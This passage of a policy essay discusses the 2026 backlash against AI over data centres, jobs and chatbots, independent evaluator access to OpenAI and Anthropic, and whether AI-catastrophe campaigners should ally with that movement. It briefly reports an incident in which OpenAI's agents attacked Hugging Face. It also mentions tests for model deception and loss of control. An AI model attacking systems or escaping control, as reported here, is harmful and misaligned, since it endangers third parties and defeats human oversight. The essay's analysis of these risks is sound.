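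| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers work inside the company | What happens inside a model during training |

Every subject in the table bears on loss of control. None of the projects is about jobs, electricity or teenagers.

The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. However, Apollo can tell the public how these limits affect its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards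 Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's. NPR reports that the assessment has already led to calls for laws against AI that builds more powerful AI.

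### What made the companies agree?

Public pressure was part of the reason, but most of it was about catastrophe. NPR writes that Altman made his promise after the Hugging Face attack, when worries about catastrophic risk had "captured public attention" and Anthropic had announced its own plan. At the signing of the Accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable". None of these statements mentions data centres, jobs or children.

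The companies had other motives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. A slower race would help the leader, and evaluators might reassure investors. Politics seems to have mattered at OpenAI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that when OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it cited the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

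Evaluators were also gaining access to models before the accident. OpenAI had let outsiders test unreleased models since GPT-4 in 2023. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. Access would therefore likely have expanded anyway, but the accident probably made it expand faster and further. Three Mile Island had a similar effect on reactor research, where trained specialists were also ready when the accident happened.

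The wider backlash may have made the accident more damaging for the AI industry. Most Americans already distrusted the industry, so it had more to fear from new laws than a popular industry, which might have called the attack a technical fault and moved on. This is plausible, but nobody involved has said so publicly. On the available evidence, the evaluator agreements are a response to fear of the worst outcome, so we can learn little from them about protest over side issues.

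### People, money and papers

Total resources for AI safety were growing quickly before the backlash. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field, 600 of them on technical research, up from about 400 in total in 2022. The estimate mostly covers organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, and it depends on judgements about whom to include. These figures imply growth of around 40% a year. At that rate, the field would reach about 1,500 people in 2026 even if the backlash had no effect.

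The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Researchers define safety broadly, and many of these articles concern ordinary reliability or fairness, so the share about catastrophe must be well below 2%. The count ends before the lawsuits and the fight over data centres, so we can't tell from it whether either changed what academics study.

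The new money for evaluation is large by comparison. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which together averages at least $400 million a year. Rough estimates put spending on AI safety research in 2024, mostly by philanthropists, at a little over $100 million. However, the new investment is expected rather than budgeted, and the partnership will also cover ordinary safeguards for business customers. Anthropic presented it as a step towards the promise in Amodei's essay, so the stated reason for it is again the risk of catastrophe.

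Some changes in the research agenda have technical causes. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, stopped making a complete explanation of them its main goal. It will concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote that month in "Interpretability team priorities update" that a complete explanation had proved very difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into readable text was working well enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring its models. The decision came after the Hugging Face attack and the November ballots, but the reasons Lindsey gave were about which methods worked.

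## Should people worried about AI catastrophe join the wider backlash?

People who already feared a catastrophe started most of the recent work on losing control of AI, and there are not many of them. When some of them rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, according to Transformer. Eight months later, whole towns in Ohio were voting against data centres. Some people who fear a catastrophe want to join this much larger movement, while others think they would lose their existing influence if they did.

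### Side roads

Alex McCoy organises left-wing allies for Humans First, a political advocacy group. He argues that Congress will eventually legislate on AI, and that the groups organised by then will shape the law. The AI industry is already organised. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI campaign funds, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Researchers cannot match that money, so McCoy thinks they need allies who can bring votes and crowds.

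McCoy also thinks the causes are connected. He calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a small group of billionaires gathering enormous power and answering to nobody. Someone who complains about a symptom may also believe in the larger danger but not think of it first.

John Sherman worked in television and video for decades before an article about AI and human extinction changed his plans. He now runs campaigns about that risk, but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants campaigners to seek out parents worried about their children and towns worried about data centres, and then talk to them about extinction.

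People who work on catastrophic risk may have little public support to lose by joining the backlash, since existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 poll. But they could lose their reputation for expertise, which can influence policy. California's law on catastrophic risk grew out of an expert panel's report, without a mass movement demanding it.

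Sherman's career shows how this can go wrong. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

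Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence, and that decades of climate campaigning have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. This is somewhat reassuring about movements in general, but a single attacker can damage a small movement's reputation much more than a large one's.

### Why extinction is a poor slogan

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public:

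- People avoid reminders of death and often dismiss a message that contains one.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic.
- People engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The researchers acknowledge that they are borrowing these ideas from other subjects and have no direct experiments showing that the ideas apply to AI. Their own test measured which messages worked, but not why. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The aim was to find out what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition.

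Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This kind of test ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show how many people would act on any of them. The rankings also depended on wording. One unpopular message lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme, and the three messages about extinction may have had similar wording problems. Jobs was the winning theme, and people in focus groups cared a great deal about it, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

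The test also took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues think the 1983 television film *The Day After* could rouse concern about nuclear war because viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima. By the same reasoning, warnings about losing control of AI may work better now that a real accident has happened.

The researchers hope that anger about everyday harms will produce rules with wider uses. Legislators shocked by teenage suicides could require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers, which would also help guard against a catastrophe. The researchers admit that legislators might stop at age limits or a symbolic ban. California's experience supports this caution, because the state put its rules on catastrophic risk and companion chatbots in separate laws.

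### The case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the commentator Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He reasoned that technical arguments about loss of control would attract few people, so organisers would have to recruit people who care about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. The demands those members liked best would then gradually take over.

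Leicht also thinks a movement could not keep up with the technology. A demand to stop at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have been unworkable two years later. Specialists can change their advice when the facts change, but a movement's members may see a new demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could even be harmful, such as a company agreeing not to release its most advanced models but continuing to use them internally.

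Leicht also worries that a movement would discredit both the public and the experts. He thinks senators voted down the 2025 ban on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. If donors worried about AI had paid to organise that opposition, the ban's supporters could have called it fake. Research on other protests suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when people can tell them apart. Leicht doubts that people could do so if the same donors supported both.

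McCoy calls this attitude "anti-politics". Another, more specific answer to the point about changing technology is that laws written with expert help go out of date too. The main duties in California's law on catastrophic risk depend partly on a fixed threshold of computing power, and companies may later learn to build equally dangerous models below it. Specialists might notice sooner than a movement would, but they would still have to persuade the legislature to change the threshold.

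Leicht's argument was about a movement that donors would have to build. By late 2026, opponents of data centres had organised themselves in nearly every state, so it would be hard to dismiss them all as the creation of a few donors. But the growth of the backlash has made the problem of drift worse, because newcomers to an established movement have little say over what it demands.

Leicht supports some popular organising. He recommends narrow groups with their own causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against sexual images of children. Workers and artists could have similar groups. These groups could support each other in particular fights, and a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest. This is close to the coalition McCoy wants. Leicht and McCoy differ mainly over whether AI safety should become a mass cause under its own name. Trippenbach and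 colleagues partly side with Leicht, agreeing that a movement focused narrowly on AI safety would be a mistake.

### Borrowing the data centre cause

Andy Masley makes a narrower objection, that banning data centres is the wrong demand. He imagines one candidate who wants to ban data centres and another who wants strict rules to prevent AI catastrophes. He thinks voters would see the first as tougher on AI, although the second would do more about the worst risks. A moratorium on data centres could therefore satisfy voters who want action without restricting the most dangerous work.

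Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, often far from anyone who might object. As of mid-2026, Masley knew of no local ban that had stopped one of these sites. Many other data centres run finished models for customers. Blocking those would make AI slower and more expensive for the public, while companies kept developing more capable models.

Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, that a one-year ban on building data centres in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centres elsewhere. Masley considers that assumption unrealistic, so he would expect an even shorter delay.

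Masley mentions no other assumptions, but a rough calculation suggests what they might be. Suppose that AI progress depended entirely on new American data centres, and that one-fiftieth of them would have been built in the state. A one-year ban would then delay AI progress by about a fiftieth of a year, or 175 hours. Narayanan's figure is about 18 to 35 times smaller. He probably assumes that new data centres contribute only a small part of AI progress, with the rest coming from better methods and existing computers.

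Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives that assumption some support. It estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so a leading company that was short of computers could try to outbid other users for existing ones. This would be harder in a large shortage, so multiplying Narayanan's figure by fifty would wrongly suggest that a national ban would cause a delay of only two or three weeks. Narayanan's figure may also be too low for Texas, which has one of the country's largest data centre industries. The state's freeze on approvals is to last until it completes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026).

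Evidence is mixed on how much local protest delays data centre construction. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites a forecast that perhaps half of the data centres due to open in 2026 would be late, partly because of local resistance. Trouble getting electricity was another big reason. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) describes ageing grids and connection delays as a far greater threat to the industry than local opposition.

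A blocked project can also move. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes one that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. The institute, a critic of the AI industry, concludes that the moratorium should be national. Masley agrees that blocked projects can move, and thinks a national moratorium might be good policy if strict export controls also stopped China from catching up. Without both measures, he sees almost no benefit for AI safety.

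The moratorium bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would restrict exports of computing equipment to countries without comparable AI laws. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that many of the conditions have nothing to do with AI safety, so the United States would be using its control over chips to impose its domestic priorities on other countries.

In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) suggests targeting chips instead of data centers. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, believes that voters want a pause on AI itself and that controlling chips is the way to get one. Polls only partly support his view of what voters want, but companies would at least find it harder to avoid a campaign about chips by moving to another county.

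Masley has another objection that would apply even if local bans worked. He thinks many popular claims about data centres and water are misleading. People who warn about AI catastrophe are already asking the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so they need a reputation for accuracy. He also worries that bad environmental statistics encourage people to see AI as wasteful and useless, which makes it harder for them to imagine it could be dangerous.

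People can join a campaign without repeating its worst arguments, and Masley knows of no AI safety group that has used the misleading figures. He wants such groups to talk honestly with opponents of data centres. That may be difficult, since campaigners seldom welcome allies who correct their claims.

### Is corporate power the common source?

Some critics reject the idea that loss of control is the main danger and everything else a side issue. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They support the opponents of data centres but see the protests as only a starting point. They also want state regulation of AI, government taxes on AI computing, limits on corporate money in politics, and AI systems under public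 control.

Schneier and Sanders doubt that fights over data centres trouble the companies much. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled, and construction went ahead. They suspect that companies would rather argue about how fast they build than about whether AI should replace teachers and doctors. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, similarly describes blocking data centres as a "tempting shortcut" and argues for democratic control over how AI develops.

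Schneier and Sanders are just as suspicious of campaigns about catastrophe. Political funds linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of the AI safety debate in a 2026 congressional primary in New York. Schneier and Sanders think both companies gain when people believe AI is so powerful that controlling it is the world's most important challenge. That is a good reason to distrust the advertising, but it does not settle whether the danger is real. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was a real incident, not something OpenAI made up for marketing.

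McCoy's diagnosis is very similar, except that he takes the risk of extinction seriously. If a few unaccountable companies cause both kinds of harm, some remedies, such as independent audits and whistleblower protection, should help with both.

Other remedies would reduce one danger but leave the other in place or make it worse. Public ownership would reduce the power of private companies, but a publicly owned AI could escape human control as easily as a private one. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build the most capable models might prevent some disasters, but it would give those companies even more power. An alliance based on hostility to the companies could therefore hold together while demanding audits but split over licences.

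### Facts that could settle the argument

Much of this dispute depends on facts that researchers could investigate. McCoy and Sherman's argument requires that people who worry about everyday harms come to worry about the worst ones too. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, but they did not estimate how warnings about present harms affect concern about extinction.

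According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low throughout. The news seems to have made people more interested in regulation but not in catastrophe. That might be enough for McCoy, who needs voters to support a broad law but not to share his reasons. But searches are a crude measure of opinion, and Annenberg's surveys found no rise in demand for regulation when opposition to data centres grew. A cheap, direct test would be to show people a story about lost jobs, then ask whether the government should test AI models for loss of control.

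Masley's fear depends on politicians stopping after one bill. California passed laws on chatbots and on catastrophic risk in the same session. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill goes further by connecting the two kinds of law. According to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), data center construction could resume only after Congress passes comprehensive AI safety legislation. Sanders also had catastrophic risk in mind. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay critical of the bill, quotes his warning that "human beings could actually lose control over the planet".

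President Trump's plan to override state AI laws is evidence that backlash against data centres may not help pass laws on catastrophic risk, because the plan spared most data centre laws but not laws on catastrophic risk. The effect seems to depend on the politician. One who already wants a law on catastrophic risk can use a data centre law as a step towards it, while one who wants to avoid such a law can offer the data centre law as a substitute. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* adds that a pause achieves little unless officials use the time to gather data and work with residents and companies.

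The remaining disagreement is whether an alliance would turn AI safety into a partisan cause. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* uses climate change as a warning. Climate campaigners appealed to everyone's children and to polar bears, yet the issue split Americans by party. The essay blames fossil fuel companies, which spent decades presenting climate policy as left-wing, and activists, who made this easier by taking up every other left-wing cause. It advises AI safety groups to avoid unrelated subjects and find champions in both parties.

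A reader of the essay drew the opposite lesson, arguing that people worried about AI avoided the left, went to work for AI companies instead, and ended up helping them race. The reader thought that joining the left would have made them more suspicious of the profit motive. The essay's advice is also hard to apply to data centres, because companies use them to develop AI. A campaign to limit computing power is about AI safety, while a campaign about a town's wells is a separate cause, even if both oppose the same data centre.

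So far, opposition to data centres has not followed party lines. Greg Abbott of Texas, a strong supporter of President Trump, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, have both restricted them. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) asks whether this can last. The midterm elections give some reason to doubt it. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) calls the backlash "a crucial element" in the Democrats' victories. When technology shares crashed that week, Trump blamed the election result, although AI shares had already been falling. Republicans could respond by competing for voters who dislike data centres or by defending the industry against Democrats. The second response would badly hurt the cause of people who fear a catastrophe, because they need laws that survive a change of government.

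### How far do past technologies resemble AI?

Both sides also argue from history. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive, argues in *The Coming Wave* that useful technologies nearly always spread. Charlie Harrison, whose work on GM crops came up earlier, responded by comparing several cases in which people restrained a technology after protests. He argued that electricity and the printing press are poor guides to whether people can restrain AI, and that better guides are technologies that powerful companies or governments wanted for similar reasons and that people opposed because of similar fears.

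Harrison then estimated how much the protests had raised the probability of each result.

| Result | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard test of technology to dim sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on new GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
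| American ban on ozone-destroying chemicals in aerosols, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on those chemicals, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are educated guesses. Harrison spent only two to four hours on most of the cases and warned readers about the uncertainty. The calculation first treated each result as certain once people had protested, which exaggerated the effect. Harrison changed the definition after a reader pointed this out. Nearly all the cases ended in some form of restraint, so they may show that protest can work, but not how often it fails.

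Other readers questioned the comparison with AI. One thought AI was more like the railways, because the potential profits and strategic advantages are so large that companies would spend billions to defend it. Harrison answered that nuclear power had also been valuable. The German government abandoned a plan to extend the lives of reactors even though it was worth about €73 billion to energy companies.

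That answer has become weaker. When Harrison wrote, OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and the industry probably spent less on lobbying than fossil fuel companies did. By 2026, American companies were spending about $750 billion a year on data centres, according to Schneier and Sanders. Fossil fuels are the only industry on that scale among Harrison's cases, and protesters there won stricter targets but did not stop the industry.

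The same reader recommended the campaign to protect the ozone layer as a model, because scientists agreed on the danger and the public asked politicians to listen to them. That campaign is closer to Leicht's preference for expert advice than to McCoy's coalition. But DuPont, the main manufacturer of the banned chemicals, expected to profit from selling substitutes, while AI companies have no obvious substitute for their most advanced models.

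Another difference is that people used GM crops, nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals before restricting them, so they could learn from experience. If the first serious loss of control over AI were irreversible, people would have no chance to learn from it. The sunlight experiment is a closer match, because opponents stopped it before anyone had used the technology on a large scale. But it was a university project, and abandoning it meant giving up far less than abandoning advanced AI would.

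Europe kept GM crops out of its fields even though American farmers went on planting them. But a country that stopped developing AI would still be exposed to a dangerous system built elsewhere, so protesters would eventually need an international agreement. Harrison credits protest with much less influence over treaties than over national decisions.

The historical comparison supports McCoy and Sherman most strongly on how to win. Opponents of GM crops succeeded by building a broad coalition and talking more about injustice than about risk. The Harvard experiment ended after Sweden's indigenous Saami Council and several environmental groups objected together. But most of these campaigners only wanted a project stopped. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe want companies to test for particular abilities, give evaluators access and report accidents. The public can demand that a legislature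 act, but specialists will still have to write those rules.
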